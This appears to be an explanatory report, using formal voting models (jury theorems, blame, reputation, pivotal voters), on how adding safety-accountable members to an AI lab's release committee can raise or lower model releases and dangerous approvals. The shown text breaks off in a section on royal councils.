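# How the share of safety-accountable members on an AI lab's board or committee affects its votes on releasing models

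## What the question is, and what counting votes predicts

At some of the companies that build the most capable AI models, a board or committee can approve, delay or stop the release of a new model. At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Other companies may also give their boards a larger role in safety. In September 2026, six AI firms and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

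Suppose the people filling a seat on an AI lab's board or committee want more cautious release decisions, so they choose someone who will face personal consequences if a released model does harm. This report asks whether that choice makes the committee more cautious, and whether a second or third such member adds to the effect. A simple count of votes suggests that the answer to both questions is yes. Several formal models of committees instead yield a non-monotonic effect, meaning one that changes direction as the share of such members grows (for example, less caution at first and more later). The assumptions behind the simple count help explain how this could happen.

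### Accountability and the qualities that come with it

A safety-accountable member faces personal consequences if a released system does harm, such as legal liability for breaching a duty, a damaged reputation or the loss of the seat. The directors of OpenAI's for-profit company come fairly close to this definition. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, those directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and the nonprofit can remove them. The fit is only approximate because a power to remove directors is weaker than a rule that they lose their seats after a harmful release.

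A safety-minded member gives safety great weight whether or not anyone holds them to account. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (roughly, making AI systems pursue what people intend), joined the SSC in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Someone who believes that will presumably vote accordingly even if no one could penalize him for a bad release. He also has a reputation to lose, so he is probably somewhat accountable too.

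Expertise is also distinct from accountability. When Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the SSC in 2024, OpenAI (2024) described him as a leading expert in cybersecurity. His expertise should help him judge whether a model could break into computer systems, but it doesn't show how much he would personally lose if he judged wrongly. A member can also be independent of management without being an expert or especially worried. Fortune (2025) reported that observers saw the SSC as more independent after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024. His departure removed management's own vote but didn't change the remaining members' incentives.

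Real appointments combine these qualities. In announcing Christiano's seat, the OpenAI Foundation cited his government work on evaluating models, his technical judgment and his record as an independent voice on the industry's safeguards. If OpenAI's releases slowed afterwards, no one could tell from that alone which quality was responsible, or whether accountability had anything to do with it.

### Two meanings of caution

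"More cautious" can mean that the committee releases fewer models, or that it makes fewer false approvals (releases of dangerous models). Holding back a safe model is a false refusal.

The number of models a committee releases and the number of dangerous models it releases can change independently. For example, a committee might review 100 models, 80 safe and 20 dangerous, and release 70 of the safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones. After a new member joins, it might release 60 safe models and the same 10 dangerous ones. Total releases would fall from 80 to 70, but the public would face the same dangers. This could happen if the new member votes against models with unclear test results, while the dangerous models have faults that the tests miss. If the new member instead reads the evidence better than her predecessor, the committee might release 76 safe models and 4 dangerous ones. The total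 would still be 80, but false approvals would fall from 10 to 4.

Outsiders can count releases fairly easily, but false approvals are much harder to count because a dangerous model that nobody happens to misuse looks just like a safe one.

### Signals, bars and pivotal votes

The formal study of such decisions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as applying to a majority vote between two options by competent, independent voters. In the usual version, each voter has a private signal, meaning imperfect evidence about the right answer. On a release committee, the signal might be a member's reading of the safety tests. If five members each have a signal that is right 70 percent of the time and vote accordingly, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time.

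The voting rule is the number of votes needed to release a model. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) considers the case where both options are equally likely beforehand to be the better one and all voters' signals are equally accurate. In that case, simple majority is the best rule for choosing the better option, among all rules under which an extra yes vote can't turn approval into rejection.

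That result assumes the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is strange for AI releases. A member who thinks a false approval is worse than a false refusal will want more than a slight probability of safety before voting yes. The member's bar for release is the probability of safety above which they would vote yes. Suppose a member counts the benefit of releasing a safe model as 1 and the harm of releasing a dangerous one as 4. If q is the probability that the model is safe, voting yes makes sense when q × 1 is greater than (1 − q) × 4, so the bar is 80 percent. If the member is also accountable and faces a personal penalty of 5 for approving a dangerous model, the 4 becomes 9 and the bar rises to 90 percent.

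On this account, accountability raises a member's bar for voting to release a model. The higher bar changes the committee's decision only if the member's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome given how the others voted. In a committee of five that needs three votes to release a model, a vote is pivotal only when the other four split two to two.

### A committee of five

The simplest model leaves out the signals and bars and gives each kind of member a fixed chance of voting yes. Ordinary members vote yes with probability 0.8 and accountable members with probability 0.4. The committee has five members, who vote independently, and it releases the AI model if at least three vote yes. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates from any real committee.

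With one accountable member on a board of five, at least three of the four ordinary members vote yes 82 percent of the time, and the model is released however the fifth member votes. The ordinary members split two against two 15 percent of the time. The accountable member then decides, and votes yes in 40 percent of those cases, which adds about 6 points. The total chance of release is 88 percent, compared with 94 percent if an ordinary member held that seat.

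The number of yes votes follows a Poisson binomial distribution, the distribution of a sum of independent yes-or-no events with unequal probabilities. Tang and Tang (2019) give the general formula in *The Poisson binomial distribution*. To find the probability of exactly k yes votes, one takes every possible group of k members, multiplies their chances of voting yes by everyone else's chances of voting no, and adds up the results. Doing this for three, four and five yes votes gives the figures below. The last column applies the same probabilities to a committee that needs all five votes.

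| Accountable members | Chance of release, three votes needed | Chance that the next seat to change is pivotal | Chance of release, all five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 15% | 33% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 77% | 39% | 8% |
| 3 | 62% | 40% | 4% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 2% |
| 5 | 32% | n/a | 1% |

Under majority rule, the first accountable member has less effect than any added later, lowering the chance of release by only 6 percentage points. Each drop equals the gap between the two kinds of member (0.8 minus 0.4) times the chance that the seat is pivotal, and with four ordinary colleagues a seat is seldom pivotal. Engineers call the same quantity for machine parts Birnbaum importance, which *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines as the probability that one component is critical to whether the whole system works. When release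 needs all five votes, the first accountable member has the largest effect, halving the chance of release from 33 to 16 percent. Someone filling a single free seat should therefore consider the voting rule first.

The release rate also depends slightly on whether a company concentrates accountability in a few seats or spreads it thinly. A committee of two accountable and three ordinary members has an average yes probability of 0.64 and releases 77 percent of the time. Five identical members at 0.64 would release 75 percent of the time. An inequality that Tang and Tang credit to Wassily Hoeffding implies that a mixed committee releases at least as often as a uniform one with the same average whenever the expected number of yes votes is three or more. With four accountable members, the mixed committee releases slightly less often than the uniform one.

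These figures measure caution only as fewer releases. Suppose each member is as likely to vote yes on a dangerous model as on a safe one, and 10 of 100 proposed models are dangerous. Going from no accountable members to three prevents about 3 approvals of dangerous models and adds about 29 refusals of safe ones, but 10 percent of the models the committee releases are still dangerous. To lower that share, the accountable members would have to vote against dangerous models more often than against safe ones.

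### Why the chance of release must fall, and what could reverse it

The steady fall in the table doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose each member draws a random number between 0 and 1 and votes yes if it is below that member's probability of voting yes. If an accountable member replaces an ordinary one and all the draws stay the same, a draw of 0.3 for that seat still gives a yes and a draw of 0.9 still gives a no, but a draw of 0.6 now gives a no instead of a yes. No draw turns a no into a yes. The other four votes don't change, so the committee has either the same number of yes votes or one fewer.

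The last step relies on the voting rule being monotone, meaning that a voter who switches from no to yes can never turn a win into a loss. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) calls this property "sensible". Majority and unanimity both have it. Under any monotone rule, losing a yes vote can stop a release but never cause one, so each additional accountable member lowers the chance of release or leaves it unchanged.

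Besides the voting rule, the argument assumes that the other members vote as they would have anyway, that the accountable member is less likely to vote yes, and that the committee sees the same proposals and evidence as before. If the effect of accountability reverses under a monotone rule, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Members may react to each other. Suppose that when an accountable colleague joins, the four ordinary members' chance of voting yes rises from 0.80 to 0.87, perhaps because they trust her to catch problems. The chance of release is then just under 95 percent, slightly higher than with no accountable member at all. The 7-point rise for each of the four ordinary members more than offsets the new member being 40 points less likely to vote yes.

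The new member's vote may also depend on how the others vote. In an extreme case, she votes yes only when the other four, all ordinary members who each vote yes with probability 0.8, split evenly. She then votes yes just 15 percent of the time, but the committee releases 97 percent of models because she votes yes whenever her vote decides the outcome. Real members are unlikely to vote this way, but they are also unlikely to vote completely independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. On a release committee, for example, a good safety report makes everyone who reads it better informed, but it also pushes their votes in the same direction. Shared evidence alone doesn't cause a reversal, so long as accountable members are less likely than ordinary members to vote yes whatever the report contains and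 nobody responds to anybody else's vote.

Accountability may also fail to lower a member's own chance of voting yes. In the earlier example, a personal penalty of 5 for a false approval raised the member's bar from 80 percent to 90. If the member also faces a penalty a quarter as large, 1.25, for a false refusal, perhaps because executives resent losing a launch to a competitor, the bar returns to 80 percent.

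Better evidence can also increase releases, even when members still require high confidence that a model is safe. Suppose a member votes yes only if she is at least 90 percent sure, and before seeing any tests she thinks a model is 85 percent likely to be safe. If the tests are right 60 percent of the time, a good result raises her confidence to only about 89 percent, so she always votes no. If accountability leads her to insist on tests that are right 90 percent of the time, a good result raises it to 98 percent. She will then get a good result and vote yes 78 percent of the time.

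Finally, the committee's membership may affect the information or proposals it receives. OpenAI has said that company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, so its members rely at least partly on management for information. Managers may also have agenda control, the power to decide which releases reach the committee, when, and in what form. If they expect a strict committee, they might hold back weaker models and submit only those for which ordinary members vote yes with probability 0.9 and accountable members with probability 0.7. A committee with three accountable members would then approve 93 percent of the models it saw, compared with 94 percent for the old committee with none. Someone who looked only at the votes would conclude that the new members had made almost no difference, because the weaker models never reached a vote.

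## Models of committees whose members take account of each other's votes

The fixed-probability model assumes that each member votes without considering the others' votes. But a member who cares about the outcome has reason to consider them, because her vote matters only when the others split in a particular way, and she can infer something from that split about the evidence they have seen. Several economists and political scientists have worked out how committees vote when every member reasons this way. In these models, adding a cautious member leads to more dangerous releases under some voting rules.

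### What a member learns from being pivotal

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. A committee that needs a unanimous vote to release a model has the same structure, and releasing a dangerous model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

Suppose a release needs the votes of all five committee members, each member's signal is right 70 percent of the time, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before the members see any test results. One member gets a signal of danger. Her vote matters only if the other four vote yes, so she can decide as if they will. If they vote as their signals suggest, the committee then holds four signals of safety and one of danger. Each signal of safety multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and her signal multiplies them by 3/7. The odds come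 to (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, which makes the model 93 percent likely to be safe. Unless she requires a higher probability than that to approve release, she should vote yes despite her own evidence.

Under a majority of three, the same reasoning leads her to vote no. Her vote decides the outcome only when the other four split two to two, so the committee holds two good signals and three bad ones, and the model is 30 percent likely to be safe.

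If everyone under unanimity voted yes regardless of the evidence, a member would learn nothing from the other four yes votes. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of voting plans in which no member could do better by changing only her own. In the unanimous committee, members with good signals vote yes, and members with bad signals vote yes just often enough that a member with a bad signal has no reason to prefer either vote. If members regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so that their bar is 50 percent, they vote yes on 58 percent of bad signals. The committee then releases 51 percent of safe models and 18 percent of dangerous ones. With a majority of three, the same members follow their signals, and the committee releases 84 percent of safe models and 16 percent of dangerous ones. Although unanimity requires more yes votes, here it produces slightly more false approvals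 and three times as many false refusals.

If the committee grows to twelve members who must all agree, false approvals rise from 18 to 21 percent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed more generally that under unanimity, both kinds of mistake can be common and a bigger jury can convict more innocent people. In the laboratory, many people vote against their own signals under unanimity, although *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that the theory predicted group decisions less well.

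### Adding accountable members to a unanimous committee

The jury model also applies when some members have a higher bar than others. Suppose ordinary members have a bar of 80 percent and accountable members one of 90 percent, as in the earlier example of a personal penalty. All five members must vote yes for a release. The table gives the equilibrium in which members of the same kind vote alike and the committee releases at least some models.

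| Accountable members | Ordinary members' yes votes on a bad signal | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 28% | 26% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 34% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 24% | 0.8% |
| 5 | n/a | 19% | 0.4% |

False approvals rise with each of the first three accountable members and fall sharply with the fourth. In a mixed committee, an accountable member always votes no on a bad signal, so her yes vote proves that her signal was good. An ordinary member knows that her own vote matters only if the accountable member has voted yes, so she is more willing to vote yes even when her own signal is bad. With three accountable members, the two ordinary ones vote yes every time, which leaves three people making the decision instead of five. The one ordinary member who remains after a fourth is added can't become any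 more willing to vote yes, so the fourth accountable member only adds another check.

This reversal can happen without anyone being careless or stupid. It is fairly small, and the committee also releases more safe models. Ordinary members, who count a dangerous release as four times as bad as a safe release is good, would prefer having three accountable members to having none, though the people a dangerous release could harm might disagree.

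Raising one member's bar to 94 percent or more has a much more drastic effect. Such a member would vote no on a bad signal even if she believed that her four colleagues always followed their own signals. Because they sometimes vote yes on bad signals, their yes votes are weaker evidence than they would be if she were right to believe that. If the other four have a bar of 80 percent, their four yes votes and a good signal of her own make her just under 94 percent sure that the model is safe. With a bar of 95 percent, she therefore always votes no, and the committee never releases a model.

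The reversal also depends on the voting rule. If three votes are enough to approve a release, it does not occur when accountable members fill the first one or two seats, even with the same bars of 80 and 90 percent. False approvals fall from 10 percent with no accountable members to 8 percent with one and 3 percent with two. The accountable members always vote no in these cases, so the ordinary members gain nothing by relying on them.

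These models assume that members vote without talking, which few boards do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identified conditions under which jurors vote according to their own evidence if they can talk first or if a split vote leads to a mistrial. In those cases, unanimity makes fewer mistakes than any other rule. Suppose the five committee members share all their signals. Members with a bar of 80 percent will release a model if at least four signals are good, which approves 53 percent of safe models and 3 percent of dangerous ones. Replacing one of them with a member whose bar is 90 percent changes nothing, because four good signals and one bad one already make safety 93 percent likely. A member with a bar of 95 percent will insist on five good signals, which cuts approvals to 17 percent of safe models and 0.2 percent of dangerous ones.

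However, adding such a strict member makes open discussion harder. A colleague with the only bad signal knows that mentioning it will block a release she favours, so she has a reason to keep quiet. This is a bigger problem when the evidence consists of members' private impressions than when it consists of test reports that everyone can read.

### Blame for voting yes

In the jury model, an accountable member cares about the committee's decision. A member who expects blame also cares about her own vote. She votes yes if the chance that her vote is pivotal, multiplied by her gain from a release, exceeds the blame she expects for a yes vote.

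Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to release a model, and one member gains 10 if it is released but expects blame of 1 if she votes yes. If each of the other four votes yes with probability 0.5, the chance of a two-two split is 0.375. Her yes vote then has an expected gain of 3.75, which exceeds the expected blame, so she votes yes. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.9, the chance of a split is 0.049 and the expected gain is only 0.49, so she votes no. She votes against a release she wants because the others will probably approve it without her, which they do 95 percent of the time.

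If all five members reason this way, they can't all leave the yes votes to each other. They might settle on three members who always vote yes and two who always vote no, which would release every model. If all five instead vote yes with the same probability, and the expected blame is 1, then in the equilibrium with the most releases each votes yes about 85 percent of the time and the committee releases 97 percent of models. Releases fall to 91 percent at a blame of 2, 78 percent at 3 and 50 percent at 3.75. Above 3.75, nobody votes yes. Heavier penalties can therefore seem to have only a modest effect before a small further increase stops all releases.

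Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, built a fuller model around the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. They point to Posicor, a blood-pressure drug that killed more than 140 people. Newspapers afterwards singled out panel members according to how they had voted. In the model, nobody gains or loses anything if the committee rejects a drug. If it approves a good drug, every member gains W. If it approves a bad one, every member loses C, and those who voted yes lose a further K. A member votes yes when

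W × P(pivotal and good) − C × P(pivotal and bad) ≥ K × P(approved and bad),

where P means the probability of the event in brackets, given her signal and a yes vote from her.

In the standard jury model, where enough independent signals reveal the truth, blame need not stop a large majority-rule committee from approving good drugs. Each vote becomes less likely to be pivotal as the committee grows, but the chance that the committee approves a bad drug shrinks just as fast. If the blame, K, isn't too large, members can keep following their signals and the committee almost always decides correctly.

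The result changes if the evidence can mislead everyone at once, for example because the clinical trials missed a rare side effect. Midjord and colleagues assume that each expert gives a slightly inaccurate reading of the best available science, which is itself sometimes wrong. As the committee grows, the chance of approving a bad drug then stops shrinking, while each member's chance of being pivotal still falls towards zero. A large enough committee therefore rejects almost everything, however small the penalty and however rarely the science is wrong.

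A committee of nine can be large enough for a member to prefer leaving the yes votes to others, even when she favours release. Suppose the evidence on a model is favourable and she knows it, but favourable evidence is wrong 5 percent of the time. Each of her colleagues reads it correctly, and votes yes, with probability 0.9. A release is worth 10 to her on balance, and she incurs a penalty of 1 if she votes for a model that turns out to be dangerous, so her expected blame for a yes vote is about 0.05. The value of that vote to her is 10 times the chance that it decides the outcome. Under majority rule, this is 0.49 in a committee of five, 0.15 in a committee of seven and slightly less than 0.05 in a committee of nine, where the expected blame outweighs it. If her colleagues read the evidence less reliably, close votes are more common, so her vote is worth more and the committee must be larger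 before she prefers not to vote yes.

Every member in this model faces the same penalty, so it describes a committee in which everyone is accountable. In a mixed committee, the number of ordinary members ought to matter a lot. Under majority rule with two accountable members out of five, the three ordinary members can release an AI model by themselves, and the accountable two can vote no and avoid blame. With three accountable members, at least one of them has to vote yes for a release to pass, so blame is much more likely to affect the committee's decisions.

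In the model, raising the penalty always makes approval less likely, unless the increase is too small to change the votes. Some other changes that Midjord and colleagues examined can either raise or lower approvals. Adding members can raise approvals at first, because the others' votes carry more information, but the fear of blame eventually outweighs this. Requiring more yes votes can also raise approvals, because the committee is less likely to approve a bad drug and expose the members who voted for it to blame, and because a pivotal member is more confident when she knows that more of her colleagues saw good evidence.

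Spreading the blame among more people doesn't necessarily help, either. The result still holds if, as the committee grows, the penalty per person shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of members. When a fixed amount of blame is split equally, each member's share shrinks faster than that, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

Members who fear blame may vote against a drug even after they have shared their information and agreed that it deserves approval, because each would prefer the others to approve it. Requiring a unanimous vote solves this problem, since a member who votes no blocks the approval she wants. With full discussion and a unanimity rule, the committee can decide as one person with all the evidence would. Unanimity can therefore work well for a board whose members fear blame and talk to each other, even though it works badly for jurors who don't talk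 before voting.

As evidence, Midjord and colleagues report that FDA panel members are 1.3 percent less likely to vote for approval for each additional member on the panel, which amounts to a 30 percent drop from the smallest panel to the largest. This is weak support for the theory because it comes from a simple regression, and the FDA might convene larger panels for more doubtful drugs.

The model leaves out blame for voting against something good. A later paper, *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs* (Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek, 2017), added this blame and found that the predictions still depend on whether the evidence can mislead everyone. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2019) then asked which rewards and penalties would reliably lead a committee to use its members' information. Rewarding members whose votes match the truth generally isn't enough, because the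 size of the reward also has to depend on what the committee decided and whether that decision was right. An AI company that penalizes directors for bad yes votes and rewards them for good no votes could therefore still have a committee that ignores its members' information.

### Blame for voting no

At a company with a launch date, the more immediate pressure on committee members may come from people who want the release. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019), in *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees*, model a committee whose members fear being blamed for voting no, for example by a job candidate they reject. Each member is an expert who judges one aspect of a project, cares only about that aspect, and can veto the whole project.

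Without any blame, such experts reject too many projects. Suppose there are five of them and the quality of each aspect is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Each expert votes yes when her own aspect scores above 0, so the committee approves 3 percent of projects. Someone who cares about the average across all five aspects would want each expert to vote yes when her aspect scores above −2/3, and the committee would then approve 40 percent. If the votes are public, a fixed blame of about 0.32 for each no vote leads the experts to use that standard. More blame makes them approve too many projects.

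Secret voting weakens the pressure from blame, because an outsider who sees only a rejection can't tell who voted no. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore find that an organisation should make votes public when members worry too little about blame and secret when they worry too much. For moderate levels of blame, publishing only the number of yes votes works better than either. If a project needs only a weak majority, secret voting is always best, since the committee already tends to approve too many projects.

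When two outside parties want opposite things, members respond to the difference between the blame they expect from each. Pressure to launch can therefore offset a penalty for bad releases, as in the earlier example of executives who resent a delay.

### Reputation and secret votes

Publishing how each member voted seems likely to make members more accountable, but its effect on releases depends on the voting rule. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models members who want to improve their own reputations. If outsiders see only the final decision, members lean towards the outcome the voting rule favours. For example, when a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often, making it even harder to pass. When individual votes are public, this effect disappears and committees accept more reforms.

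Publishing the votes could therefore lead to more releases in a lab where releases need a supermajority. Where a release goes ahead unless a supermajority objects, the same logic suggests that publishing the votes would make the committee more willing to object and so lead to fewer releases. Levy also finds that secret voting can lead to better decisions than public voting if the organisation combines it with the right voting rule.

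*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) describes another way reputation can distort decisions. In its model, a committee of two considers a project that looks like a bad idea before anyone examines it, and launches it only if both members agree. A competent member reads the evidence correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than chance. Outsiders see whether the committee launched the project but never learn whether it was good.

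Suppose a committee has two members, each 50 percent likely to be competent, and launches only when both members' readings are good. A launch then shows that the members agreed, which competent people do more often, so outsiders raise their estimate of each member's competence to 60 percent. A refusal may mean that they disagreed, so the estimate falls to 45 percent. Members who care about this estimate have a reason to launch even when one reading was bad, and to hide any disagreement. Visser and Swank note that dissents made up only 8 percent of the votes on policy directives at the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee between 1966 and 1996.

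In this model, concern for reputation pushes members toward whichever decision looked unlikely beforehand. If everyone expects an AI lab to release its models, a refusal may signal that the members agree, so this concern would favour caution. The prediction also depends on outsiders never finding out whether the decision was right. It therefore applies better to dangers that stay hidden than to a disaster that makes the news, where blame for individual votes seems more relevant.

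Members may care about reputation to different degrees, and those who care most have the strongest reason to play down bad news in discussion. Visser and Swank favour a unanimity rule when members can't distort what they know, because it gives the decisive vote to the member who cares least about looking competent. When members can distort what they know, a company has to weigh that benefit against how much they will honestly share with each other. Someone held accountable mainly through their reputation for good judgment may be an unreliable source of bad news.

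### Choosing members to fit the voting rule

Many safety committees need specialists, such as one in cyberattacks and another in biological weapons. In *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee*, Name Correa and Yildirim (2020) ask how much such experts should favor their own specialties. "Bias" in their model means the extra weight a member puts on her own area, not a general leaning for or against approval. An unbiased member cares equally about every area, although she can judge only her own. The person who appoints the committee also weighs every area equally but prefers to avoid change unless the project is clearly worthwhile.

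The best degree of bias changes direction as the required majority grows. In a worked example with eleven members, the appointer wants the least biased experts if approval takes five votes or fewer. If it takes seven to nine votes, she wants the most biased. At ten votes the best bias is about 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at eleven it is 0.45. (At six votes, bias makes no difference.)

The reason is again what a member can infer from being pivotal. When approval takes few votes, she is pivotal only if most of her colleagues have voted no. That is a bad sign about the areas she can't judge, so an unbiased member raises her standard, as the appointer would wish. When approval takes seven to nine votes, being pivotal is a good sign, and an unbiased member would lower her standard too far, while a biased member would still rely on her own evidence. But when approval must be close to unanimous,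 fully biased experts veto too many good projects, so the appointer prefers experts who are only partly biased.

With the example's numbers, a committee that needs all eleven votes approves 38 percent of projects if its members are unbiased, and about 1 in 2,000 if they are fully biased, meaning that they care only about their own areas. If a single yes vote is enough, an unbiased committee approves 62 percent and a fully biased one approves nearly everything. A lab's committee of specialists who each care only about their own area could thus release far fewer models than an unbiased committee if it requires unanimity, or many more if one yes vote is enough.

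A committee's designer sometimes wants stronger evidence for approval than its members do. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) shows why requiring more votes isn't enough to fix this. In one example, nine members would approve a proposal if three of them had good signals, but the designer wants five good signals. If the rule requires five yes votes, a member with a bad signal affects the outcome only when exactly four others vote yes. Four good signals are enough for her, so she votes yes too, and the vote count no longer reflects the members' signals.

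The best rule the designer can adopt approves only when the number of yes votes is neither too low nor too high. If the designer's bar is high enough, the rule must reject some of the highest yes counts, unless it ignores the votes. Ancient Jewish courts had a similar rule: a unanimous guilty verdict in a capital case led to acquittal. Such a rule isn't monotone, so the earlier proof that each accountable member can only reduce releases wouldn't apply to it.

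Few companies would adopt a rule like this. But Kattwinkel and Winter also prove that the designer gets her ideal outcome only if the members would approve at the same number of good signals as she would. A penalty that makes members require as many good signals as the designer does therefore solves the problem, but a much larger one makes them more cautious than she wants.

### When colleagues leave the checking to someone else

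In most of these models, members already have their evidence when they vote. Members of a real committee also decide how carefully to read a safety report, and they may read less carefully if a colleague's reputation depends on catching problems. The following illustration assumes this behaviour rather than deriving it from an equilibrium.

Suppose a committee of five is voting on whether to release a dangerous model, and release requires three yes votes. Ordinary members vote yes with probability 0.4 if the committee has no accountable members. If it has at least one, ordinary members leave the checking to the accountable members and vote yes with probability 0.8. Accountable members vote yes with probability 0.2.

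| Accountable members | False approvals if ordinary members don't change | False approvals if they leave the checking to others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 25% | 85% |
| 2 | 18% | 65% |
| 3 | 13% | 35% |
| 4 | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% |

The first accountable member raises false approvals from 32 to 85 percent. The committee is still slightly less safe with three accountable members than with none, and only the fourth makes it safer. A rise in the ordinary members' chance of voting yes from 40 to just over 45 percent would cancel the benefit of the first appointment.

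The assumption that an ordinary member's chance of voting for a dangerous model doubles to 80 percent is probably too strong for a majority vote. An ordinary member who thought about it would realise that her accountable colleague has only one vote out of five and can't stop the others from approving the model. Correa and Yildirim find that when approval must be unanimous, members with no information of their own always vote yes and leave the decision to those who know more. In a committee of five that needs three votes, with good and bad signals equally likely, they vote yes only half the time. Relying on the accountable member makes more sense under unanimity because she can block a release. But with the same voting probabilities as before, adding one accountable member still raises false approvals from 1 to 8 percent, and it takes three to bring them below the starting level.

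Existing theory suggests that a distinguished member could lead the rest of a committee to work either less or more. According to *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026), outsiders may credit that member with the committee's successes, which gives the others less reason to make an effort. But the others may also work harder to impress a colleague they respect. There is little causal evidence about which happens.

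The assumption would also be implausible if ordinary members faced serious consequences for a bad release, or if each had to submit a written assessment before hearing anyone else's. It would be more plausible if the accountable member chaired the safety review and the others saw only her summary. But they might then vote against release more often when her summary was negative, whereas in the illustration they vote for release 80 percent of the time whatever she finds.

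## Models of voting within a ruling elite

Royal councils, juntas and cabinets resemble release committees in that some of their members answer to outsiders and others don't. Political economists have modelled how such groups decide on wars, purges and reforms. The most useful model here would show how a group's decisions change as accountable members are added one at a time. We know of no such model, though the literature is large and one may exist.

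In *Modeling Responsible Elite*, Tsodikova, Chebotarev and colleagues (2019) consider the size of a conscientious group. Their model has a society vote on a series of random proposals, each of which makes some people richer and others poorer. Selfish voting can leave everyone worse off over time. For example, a proposal that gives 1 to each of three people and takes 2 from each of two others passes by three votes to two, although it lowers the total by 1. A "responsible elite", whose members care partly about themselves and partly about society, prevents this, and it helps society about as much as an equally large group of altruists would. But the elite's members are voters in a society rather than members of a ruling council, and nobody holds them to account, so they are closer to safety-minded members than to safety-accountable ones.

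Other models vary the number of votes needed, the identity of the pivotal member, or what a leader loses by making a particular mistake.

### The pivotal member

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) model each country's government as one pivotal decision-maker. In a monarchy this is the monarch, and in an oligarchy it can be the median member. Both countries know how rich the other is and how likely each is to win a war. The model varies the decision-maker's "political bias", which is their share of the gains from war divided by their share of the losses. A general who would keep 30 percent of the plunder but owns 10 percent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. The model represents accountability as a lower bias, so a leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

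For example, take two equally rich countries with equal chances of winning. War costs each of them a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. A decision-maker with bias B wants war if

B × 0.5 × 0.4 > 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4,

which means a bias above 1.5.

If a majority vote is added to this model, accountable members change the decision only once they are a majority. Suppose a council of five goes to war if three members want to. Ordinary members have a fixed bias of 2, and accountable members have a fixed bias of 0.8. With two or fewer accountable members, the median member has a bias of 2 and the council always chooses war. With three or more, the median member has a bias of 0.8 and the council always chooses peace.

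An accountable member's effect on a release committee also depends on whom she replaces. Suppose all five members read the same safety report and agree on how likely the model is to be safe, but each has a different bar for how likely that must be before voting for release. If their bars are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and release needs three votes, the committee releases any model that it considers more than 70 percent likely to be safe. If an accountable member with a bar of 95 percent replaces the member whose bar is 80, the three members with the lowest bars can still approve the same models as before. If she instead replaces the member whose bar is 50, the third-lowest bar rises to 80 percent and the committee becomes stricter.

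The effect also has a limit. In the second case, a newcomer with a bar of 81 percent would have changed the committee's decisions as much as one with a bar of 95 percent. Under majority rule, a heavier personal penalty makes no difference once a member's bar is higher than that of the next colleague whose vote could approve the release. If release needs all five votes, the strictest member decides, so the first member with a bar of 95 percent raises the committee's bar to 95 percent, and adding more members with the same bar doesn't raise it further.

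Releases declined gradually in the fixed-probability model because its members voted partly at random, so every seat was sometimes pivotal. Voting on real committees is probably somewhere between random and fully predictable. The more predictable the members are, the more the effect of adding an accountable member depends on whether she changes who holds the pivotal seat.

Jackson and Morelli also explain why a country might want a biased decision-maker. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 2 wants war, while an unbiased rival doesn't. If the two can make a binding agreement in which the rival pays between 5 and 10 percent of its wealth, both decision-makers are happier than they would be with a war. The threat of war earns the first country money, unless its leader is so biased that no payment is enough. By the same logic, an AI company negotiating a joint slowdown with a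 competitor might get better terms if its pivotal director were eager to release. That would give the company a reason to keep accountable members out of the pivotal seat.

### The king's council

Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, vary the number of votes needed to stop a ruler. In their model, a king and other powerful people form a council, and in each period any member can fight for the throne. The winner can then persecute surviving members and seize their property, unless enough of the council votes against it. Conflict arises because a king can't make a binding promise to spare anyone, and it can occur even when no one has secret information.

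If a single no vote blocks persecution, each member can protect himself, so the throne isn't worth fighting for. If blocking takes two or more, the king can always seize the property of at least one member. Suppose the property is worth 10 and a challenger has a one in five chance of winning. He then gains 2 on average, before costs, so he will fight if fighting costs less than that. Staying out doesn't protect him, because the next king may persecute him.

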